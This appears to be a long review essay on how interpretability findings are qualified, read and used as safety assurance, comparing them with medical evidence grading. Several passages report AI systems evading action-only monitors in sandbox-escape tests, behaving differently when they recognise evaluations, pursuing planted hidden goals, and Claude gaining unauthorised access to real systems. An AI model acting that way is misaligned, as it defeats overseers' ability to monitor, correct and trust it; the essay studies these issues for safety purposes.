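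Sometimes a laboratory publishes other people's judgement next to its own. Anthropic did this for a 2026 report on whether Claude has something like a global workspace, a mechanism that some neuroscientists associate with consciousness. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote commentaries, and one of the contributors, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Dehaene and Naccache disclosed that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Readers learn more from a partial replication by a researcher at a rival company than from any confidence label, as long as people who cite it make clear that it covered only some of the findings.

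Outside reviewers may also need to qualify their own work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state at the top of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that the company could have vetoed publication.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's interpretability team publishes its own series of progress updates, a tier below papers and modelled on Anthropic's updates. Readers can infer little about the strength of the evidence from the label, because the series includes both the comparison of SAE probes with linear probes, which reports measurements on thousands of prompts, and the essay explaining Google DeepMind's change of strategy, which is mostly argument.

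Smith and colleagues were more informative in the first of those posts, where they told readers they had predicted the opposite result. A finding that contradicts both a team's prediction and its earlier investment is less likely to result from selective reporting, though it can still be wrong for other reasons.

OpenAI's researchers separated firm from tentative results in the abstract of *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). They trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which makes circuits easier to trace. They called their results on explaining ordinary, dense models preliminary, and said that keeping the sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained a challenge. Someone who reads only the abstract therefore knows that the method doesn't yet explain a commercial chatbot.

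The title of another OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), has no such qualification. Some models fine-tuned on bad examples from one narrow area, such as insecure code, start to behave badly in general. The researchers found SAE features associated with this behaviour and changed it by steering along them. "Control" fairly describes what happens under steering, but it's on the top rung of Joshi and colleagues' codebook because a reader could take it to mean that these features also drive the behaviour when nobody intervenes.

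### One biomarker in two documents

Goodfire is a startup that sells interpretability tools and services. In January 2026, it published a result from its work with Prima Mente, a company that trains AI models on human biological data. Prima Mente's model Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in a blood sample. Goodfire wanted to know which properties of the fragments the model relies on.

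Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that probes on the last layer of Pleiades could read both the length of a DNA fragment and its methylation, a chemical mark that other researchers had already linked to Alzheimer's. The probes couldn't show which of the two mattered for the diagnosis, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate each feature's influence on the result. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

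They then tested the idea without Pleiades. They computed seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamples of the training data. The 81 people in the training data came from one Oxford study, and about half had Alzheimer's. They tested a simple classifier on 25 people from a separate study, and built others the same way from measurements used in earlier work.

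| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

In its subtitle, Goodfire claims that the classifier based on fragment length generalises better than the previously reported kinds of biomarker. The data support this only weakly. If the first two scores in the table were independent, the gap of 0.23 between them would have a standard error of about 0.16, so a true gap of zero would still be plausible. But both classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, and a comparison that accounts for this could be more precise. Goodfire doesn't report an interval for the difference.

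The researchers also tried their final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than chance (0.51). They inferred that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier might also have failed because the laboratory had collected or sequenced those samples differently, which Goodfire lists as a general concern for this kind of data. A single study with Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people would distinguish between the two explanations.

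In its limitations section, Goodfire states the most important points clearly. It calls the work an "early proof-of-concept", says the sample is small and comes from a limited population, and explains that interpretability can show which features drive a model's predictions but not whether those features reflect the biology of the disease. Fragment length, for example, might correlate with something else that differed between the groups.

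The same result also appears in Goodfire's customer story *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, which gives no sample sizes, scores or intervals but links to the research post. Goodfire writes there that the results could lead to clinical uses "if validated" and that experiments are under way.

Some of the other wording in the customer story is stronger than in the research post. In the research post, Goodfire describes the performance of Pleiades as comparable to that of leading protein-based biomarkers. The customer story calls it "state-of-the-art" for early detection. But the Alzheimer's patients in the Oxford study already had a clinical diagnosis, so the data in the research post don't show that the model can detect the disease early. The customer story also lists an ablation of the main signals as one of the steps, but the research post doesn't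 describe one.

The biggest overstatement, however, is in both titles. "Identify a novel class of biomarkers" suggests that the biomarkers work, when the evidence is a promising score on 25 people. A more accurate summary isn't much longer:

An analysis of Pleiades suggested that DNA fragment length could help detect Alzheimer's. A classifier based on fragment length did better than chance on 25 new people, and larger tests are under way.

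This version also makes clearer what interpretability contributed. The analysis gave researchers a hypothesis, which they then checked with an ordinary statistical test. They could have compared the three types of measurement without looking inside Pleiades, so the analysis's practical value depends on how much time it saved. Goodfire says it hadn't expected fragment length to matter, which is some evidence that the analysis changed what its researchers tried.

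### Two accounts of readable neurons

Anthropic (2023) wrote without hedging that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. This view was a large part of the case for sparse autoencoders, and two publications from late 2026 challenge it.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

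The essay uses nearly every device available to a cautious author. Its subtitle calls it a working hypothesis, and Cammarata describes the audits behind the numbers as preliminary. Cammarata explains in a long footnote that the 90% depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what someone is willing to call one job. In smaller samples, looking only at strong activations, Cammarata judged about 97% not to be arbitrary mixtures, which is a looser standard than having one main job. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important and once removed it, but early reviewers felt "unanchored" without even a rough number.

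In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons, and it became a standard example of a network packing unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks they misread it and knows of no other published circuit like it. This admission should raise readers' trust in the essay somewhat, but it also shows that an influential claim rested on one example for several years.

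The title conveys none of this caution. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, has a milder title and conclusion. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are more interpretable than researchers had assumed, but accept that some have several unrelated roles. They studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage.

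The second figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. The description "Colorado" is enough to separate passages about Colorado from random ones, but it might fail on passages about Utah. Tigges and colleagues state the comparison next to the number in their abstract, so a careful reader can allow for it. They also ran harder tests. In one, when a neuron was strongly active, simulating it from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

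The other account is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as which texts activate them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

The 1% figure can't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two measure different things. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. Conversely, a neuron with five unrelated functions, each in a different kind of text, would count as messy by Cammarata's standard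 but might never contribute two concepts at once.

The two accounts also differ in how they present practical value. Cammarata argues that the neuron results make the outlook for the whole field far better. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report mixed results in the first paragraph of their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they did better than keyword searches and steered models about as well as trained methods.

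Within weeks, inneratom-ai (2026) tested one of Goodfire's numbers on more models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the model that Goodfire had tested, Tigges and colleagues had put the share of active neurons needed at about 8%. inneratom-ai also counted a component that they had left untouched and got 12% or 18%, depending on how it ranked the neurons.

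The finding that a minority of neurons accounts for most of a model's behavior held up, but the exact share depended on the model and the counting rule. The critic's title also overstates the evidence. Needing more neurons in a larger network doesn't show that each neuron is hard to understand, and inneratom-ai has only announced a study of the 90% claim, which is what the word "clean" mostly refers to.

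### What gets lost in a summary

Researchers often repeat a number without its conditions. A post by inneratom-ai repeats Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, but leaves out that the figure came from preliminary audits and depended on thresholds. The post also tests a second number, and it explains that number's conditions carefully because the test had to match them exactly. Researchers seem more likely to keep a qualification when they plan to rerun the experiment than when they only mention the result.

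A summary is more likely to omit a caveat in the limitations section than one in the sentence that states the result, because it can leave out the section without changing any of the original wording. Goodfire's warning about 25 test subjects was lost this way, while "if validated" survived because it was part of the sentence about clinical uses. When Shone and Dunlap summarise their first post in the second, they keep the important words "at once" but omit the 1% figure. In the shorter summary at the top, they omit both and write only that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

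Notices and publication tiers are the easiest qualifications to omit when citing a result, because they apply to the whole page rather than to a specific claim. Someone who links to the "desperation" result has to remember to mention that it came from an informal update. Olsson and colleagues' grades are more likely to be repeated because the abstract contains a short version of them. It therefore helps to put the qualification in the same sentence as the result, and in the title if the title makes a claim.

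Commercial incentives might explain some of the differences in wording. Goodfire sells interpretability services, and companies write customer stories to attract customers. Anthropic sells models and uses interpretability findings in its arguments about their safety. But we can't infer motives from the documents, and there are other possible explanations. Customer stories have less space than research posts and a different audience. Medical researchers usually report confidence intervals, which may be why Goodfire included them for the biomarkers and Anthropic did not for its comparison of ten groups of features.

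Some of the evidence also does not fit a simple explanation based on incentives. Goodfire published the limits of a result that it uses to win customers, and Google DeepMind published the failure of autoencoders that its own team had built. In an essay on its plans for controlling what models learn, Goodfire calls its work on reducing hallucinations a "very early example" and says the research is only beginning. Separating the effect of incentives from that of genre would require comparing the same type of document across many organisations, or following how one team words similar results before and after it has something to sell.

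## What readers make of interpretability evidence, and its use as assurance

A qualification helps only readers who notice it and adjust their confidence. In the experiments that come closest to testing this, researchers gave people explanations of AI systems and measured how much they trusted the results.

### Experiments on people

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, whose job includes catching a model's mistakes. They watched 11 use two popular tools to look for common problems in a model, and then surveyed 197. One tool, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. The other fits a model simple enough to plot as one curve per input. The data scientists over-trusted and misused both tools, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study shows that professionals misread explanations, but it doesn't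 show whether they would have done better without them, because everyone in it used a tool.

In a series of experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw a black box that made the same predictions. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing inside the model also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

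In other experiments, explanations did make people more compliant. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong.

In a larger test with professionals, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI assistance, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

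| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray, which should have revealed that the biased model was relying on the wrong things. They recovered about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In this study, explanations didn't make bad advice more harmful, but they gave little protection against it.

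Explanations can be a good defence against overreliance on AI when checking is easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI system's help across five studies. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made an answer much quicker to verify than to work out.

Two studies from 2025 extend this work to language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al.), an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al.) found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer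 even when the answer was no more accurate.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to people reading interpretability papers. The participants judged one case at a time, usually quickly, with an explanation of that case. A reader of research judges a general claim, has more time and often knows the subject. But the reader's task is harder to check, since verifying a path through a maze takes seconds and rerunning a circuit analysis can take weeks. The maze studies suggest that people over-rely on explanations most when verification is difficult.

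In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) tested readers directly by giving them short explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about the brain. The added sentence made explanations more satisfying to 81 members of the public and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts. A mention of "layer 11" in an interpretability paper might impress non-specialists in the same way.

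Expertise doesn't reliably protect readers from overstated wording either. Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, half in the original overstated wording and half rewritten to remove the overstatement. Those who read the overstated version rated the treatment's benefit about 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale. The confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be tiny, but the study is the best evidence here that the wording of a research abstract changes what a professional reader believes.

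### Evidence inside an argument about risk

When a company decides whether to deploy a model, interpretability findings become part of the model's assurance, the evidence that justifies trusting it. The most structured form of assurance is a safety case, which breaks a conclusion such as "this model is safe enough to deploy" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases.

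Anthropic's overall risk ratings have risen as its models improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. By August the rating was "low".

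Interpretability plays a modest part in these arguments. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic claims that the model could not undermine the company's alignment assessment, the tests that look for bad behaviour and hidden goals. The evidence for this claim includes the model's unreliability on complex tasks, exercises with deliberately misaligned models, and interpretability work that Anthropic fairly calls "exploratory". Interpretability therefore helps to show that the behavioural tests are believable, which is much less than showing from the model's internals that it is safe.

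Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) attaches a likelihood to almost every step of the argument about misalignment. Part of it concerns "pervasive" misalignment, which would show up across a broad range of inputs.

| Claim | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Severe pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| The same, judging by earlier models | Unlikely |
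| The same, judging by attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| The same, judging by how these models were trained | Somewhat unlikely |
| The same, judging by the alignment assessment | Unlikely |
| Catastrophic harm from it would be mitigated | Somewhat likely |

Readers can disagree with one line of the table and see how that affects the conclusion, which they can't do with a single grade for the whole report. The table also shows four separate arguments, none stronger than "unlikely", combining to give "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the arguments could fail independently, but several depend on the first row. A good record in earlier tests proves little if a model has covert capabilities, meaning those that would let it deliberately get round the company's oversight.

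Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the first claim holds, and puts the chance of severe, unnoticed misalignment at 1% if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. More than three quarters of that comes from the case where the first claim is wrong, so more evidence for the other claims would hardly help unless it remained valid in that case. Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if the first one did, and puts stronger covert capabilities first in its list of limitations.

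Interpretability could supply evidence of that kind, because it doesn't depend on what a model reveals in its output. But nobody can yet collect all the evidence that the report's definition of misalignment calls for. Under that definition, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it, for instance with the help of "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist", would object to it. This includes scheming that never shows in the output. Anthropic therefore has to argue mostly from behaviour and from the limits of what its models can do.

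### Outside readers of the same report

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument claim by claim. He accepts that severe pervasive misalignment is unlikely but finds several of the supporting arguments weak, especially the one that Anthropic's eight risk scenarios are enough to cover the rest. Anthropic's reasoning implied that the risk from those scenarios was very low, but the company raised its grade to "low" because the reasoning itself might be wrong. Mowshowitz thinks this was right. It's a useful precedent, since a grade that allows only for errors its authors have thought of will usually be too confident.

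The evaluation group METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but they credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their verdict covers the whole argument and doesn't grade the interpretability evidence separately.

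This amounts to two grades, one for the conclusion and a much lower one for the argument. The distinction matters because the reason for agreeing with the conclusion won't hold for long. If the risk is low because models aren't yet capable enough, the conclusion's grade should fall with each stronger model, even if the company repeats every test and gets the same results. The blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the review in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low. Unlike many summaries, this keeps both grades, but it omits the reason for agreeing.

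An outside grade also depends on what the reviewer could see. For the 2025 pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) could also use its own measurements of the model's abilities. METR describes the October review, which was based on the internal report alone, as relatively lightweight. It adds that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of the conclusions changed during the company's review.

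More access wouldn't solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verifying is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. The numbered claims in the August report go some way towards meeting that need, but nobody can check "somewhat unlikely" without knowing what observation would change it to "somewhat likely".

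Lan and colleagues worry that decision-makers in medicine and other high-stakes areas may ignore sound findings for lack of a way to certify them. But they also warn that passing a checklist could create a false sense of rigour. Both worries can be right, because a reader who can't tell good evidence from bad will trust some of it too much and some too little.

### A percentage from inside the model

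Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a more specific use of interpretability. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect this awareness to something the model did.

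*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might just write a more careful answer.

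Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the audit's results. Suppose the audit found bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts, all among the 57% where awareness had no visible influence. If the model would have misbehaved equally often in the rest without that influence, the true rate would be 1%/0.57, or about 1.8%. But dividing by 0.57 can't correct a measured rate of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was zero until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Researchers can estimate the size of the effect with an intervention like that, but not by counting aware transcripts.

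The share of aware transcripts also depends on what counts as awareness. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is consistent with the 43%, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act (2024) uses explanation for a different purpose. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits and interpret its output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

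The Act's warning against over-reliance appears in the same article as its mention of interpretation tools, which fits the experiments rather well. But these articles concern people using a system's output. They don't require anyone to show that a described mechanism is the real one, or to state how certain an explanation is. A provider could supply a persuasive heat map that would fail a comparison with a randomised network, and a user would be unlikely to notice.

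### Can internal evidence replace visible reasoning?

The main alternative today to looking inside a model is reading the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from many organisations, recommends investing in this method but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour, as all other known oversight methods do.

Monitoring AI models is getting less dependable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds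 that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the institute expected.

UK AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, which leaves room for interpretability to help. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. Pressure to rely on internal evidence is growing before anyone knows how often that evidence misses something. An auditor who loses access to honest written reasoning and turns to a probe may be giving up a method with known weaknesses for one whose weaknesses are unknown.

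### What a clean result means

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for interpretability as a test in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use other methods to train a model to behave well, then use interpretability to test independently whether the training had worked. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

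The difficult part of a scan is interpreting one that finds nothing. Let p be the chance of a hidden problem before the scan and m the miss rate, the share of real problems that the scan fails to find. If the scan never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model with a clean result still has the problem is

pm/(pm + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10%.

| Miss rate | Chance of a hidden problem after a clean result |
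|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| Unknown, with 5% and 90% equally likely | 5.0% |

A clean result is very reassuring if the scan's miss rate is 5%, but it barely changes anything if the rate is 90%. The last row is the usual situation. The answer there depends on the average of the two miss rates, 47.5%, so even with a fifty-fifty chance that the rate is only 5%, the scan is about as informative as one that misses half of all problems.

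The way to learn the miss rate is to hide problems on purpose and count how many a team finds. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not find it.

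This was an encouraging result for auditing, but three successes out of three for the teams with full access are compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. Auditors would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The 59 problems would also have to resemble those that arise by accident, and how researchers plant a problem affects how easy it is to find. Because the audit combined interpretability with other methods, the result can't show how often interpretability alone would have missed the goal.

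Ordinary transcript searches can miss incidents too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, after an AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic later explained in its assessment of the incidents that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while assembling material for METR. The first search therefore missed at least one incident, and it may have missed others that nobody has found. Mowshowitz, writing about the original three, asked how sure the company could be that it would notice a misaligned model if it had needed a retrospective review to notice those incidents.

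Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach will give high confidence that a very capable model isn't deceptive. Interpretability tools make errors, and failing to find deception doesn't show its absence. Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several, and says that purely behavioural methods also have serious problems.

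Clean results from several methods give more assurance than one only if the methods don't all miss the same problems. If three methods each miss half of all problems and their failures are independent, all three miss only one problem in eight, and three clean results reduce a 10% risk to 1.4%. If they all miss the same problems, three clean results reduce the risk only to 5.3%, the same as one. The value of adding interpretability therefore depends less on its own miss rate than on whether it catches what the other methods miss. It could help with a model that recognises tests, since such a model can behave perfectly throughout while its activations show that it has detected the test. It would probably help less with a model whose training has taught it to hide a goal from both its written reasoning and its internal monitors.

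Some critics think weak evidence can be worse than none because it can give people false confidence. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, warned that the research could create a false sense of control. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of the field they survey, and say that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. The experiments on explanations make false confidence a plausible risk, but they don't show that it has affected a deployment decision. In METR's review, by contrast, outside readers marked down the argument for a reassuring conclusion.

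False reassurance also comes partly from how results are reported. When a paper says only "We found no sign of deception", readers have to guess the method's miss rate, and many will assume it is zero. If the paper adds that the method detected 12 of 20 planted examples, readers can estimate a miss rate of about 40%. At that rate, finding no sign of deception would lower a 10% risk only to about 4%.

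## Evidence hierarchies in medicine and what carries over

Medical researchers have spent decades developing ways to tell readers how far to trust a result. An older approach ranks types of study, with randomised trials near the top. A newer one, GRADE, rates all the evidence about one effect of a treatment. Some proposals for grading interpretability claims borrow from GRADE, so its record in medicine matters here.

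### Ranking designs and rating evidence

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so any other difference between the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure, is due to chance. In an observational study, researchers compare people who received the treatment with people who didn't. The two groups may have differed from the start, a problem known as confounding.

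Evidence pyramids rank study designs by how well they cope with such problems. Jerkert (2021), in *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies*, quotes a typical one, which runs roughly as follows, strongest first:

1. Systematic reviews of randomised trials, or n-of-1 trials
2. Single randomised trials, or observational studies with a dramatic effect
3. Non-randomised studies that follow a treated group and a comparison group
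4. Case series, case–control studies and comparisons with past patients
5. Reasoning from mechanisms

Some hierarchies rank the n-of-1 trial, in which a single patient switches between treatments, above every other design. Jerkert attributes this ranking to the question being asked. An n-of-1 trial is an excellent guide to what works for the patient who took part, but it can't show the average effect in a population.

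A trial's place in an evidence pyramid doesn't depend on how well researchers ran it or whether other trials disagreed with it. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) addresses this by rating the whole body of evidence for each outcome separately. Knowing which patients got the drug could easily bias an assessor's ratings of pain, but it would hardly affect a count of deaths. The same trial can therefore give strong evidence about one outcome and weak evidence about another. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations have endorsed or are using the system.

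### How GRADE works

GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. They express how sure reviewers are that the true effect lies in a particular range, or on one side of a threshold such as "no effect". In the standard version, which Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, describe, evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then look for five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is very serious:

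- Risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies.
- Inconsistency, where studies give very different results and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness, where the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question. Trials in people with diabetes, for instance, are only indirect evidence about everyone with heart disease.
- Imprecision, where the results are compatible with both a useful effect and no effect.
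- Publication bias, where studies with disappointing results are probably missing.

Publication bias can distort a whole literature. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them (51%) positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive.

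Three things can raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. The first is a large effect, because few confounders are strong enough to produce one. Reviewers consider raising the rating one level if a treatment more than doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs, which would justify raising the rating one level. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the treatment produces more of the effect. The third is that any remaining bias would probably have worked against the result. Core GRADE, a simplified version of GRADE from 2025, keeps only the first two.

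A dose-response gradient can appear even when the exposure doesn't cause the disease. Several studies found that pancreatic cancer was more common among people who drank more coffee, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

In a 1965 lecture, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal: strength, consistency, specificity, the order of events in time, a dose-response gradient, biological plausibility, coherence with existing knowledge, experiment and analogy. Hill offered them as viewpoints and said that none could settle the question and none was indispensable, though later textbooks often present them as a checklist. The coffee studies show why a checklist would have been a mistake, since an association can be consistent and have a gradient without being causal.

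GRADE also separates certainty from the strength of a recommendation. A guideline panel weighs benefits, harms, costs and what patients value, then recommends for or against a treatment, either strongly or conditionally. Under *Core GRADE 7*, panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. But high certainty that a drug has a tiny benefit and unpleasant side effects is no reason to recommend it strongly.

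### Rating one claim

Schünemann and colleagues use the example of a review of nine trials on whether compression stockings prevent blood clots on long flights. The review gives three different ratings.

| Outcome | Without stockings | With stockings | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomless clots in deep veins | 10 per 1,000 people | 1 per 1,000 | High |
| Clots in surface veins | 13 per 1,000 people | 6 per 1,000 | Moderate |
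| Swelling, from 0 to 10 | 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower | Low |

All three ratings start at high. For symptomless deep-vein clots, stockings cut the risk to 0.10 times the risk without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.26. Even 0.26 would be a large reduction, and the reviewers found no other serious problem, so the rating stays at high.

For clots in surface veins, the relative risk was 0.45, but the interval runs from 0.18 to 1.13. Because that range includes no effect and even a slight increase in risk, the rating drops one level for imprecision.

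Swelling has the most precise result of the three, with an interval of only 4.5 to 4.9 points, but a narrow interval doesn't show that the measurement is accurate. The reviewers took off one level for indirectness because nobody had validated the scale, and one for risk of bias because the measurement wasn't blinded.

The short claim was about "blood clots", and it can't be given a single grade until someone specifies which kind. Travellers presumably care most about clots that make them ill, but none of the 2,821 participants had one, so the trials can't show whether stockings prevent them. A reviewer who relied on the symptomless clots instead would have to lower the rating for indirectness.

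### How well the grades work

For a grade to be useful, different people should reach the same one from the same evidence. *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (2013) tested this with 16 outcomes. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 among trained beginners and 0.72 among members of the GRADE Working Group. It was only 0.40 for GRADE's first version, though that was measured with a different statistic. Other tests have been less encouraging, particularly for the individual reasons behind a grade, such as risk of bias, where agreement was sometimes barely better than chance.

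Grades should also predict which findings will last. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and Evans, 2015) tested a version of GRADE used by US government-funded review centres. Pairs of researchers graded 160 bodies of evidence, and the team checked whether each estimate stayed stable as new studies came in. The team had also asked 208 people who write or use reviews what they expected from each grade.

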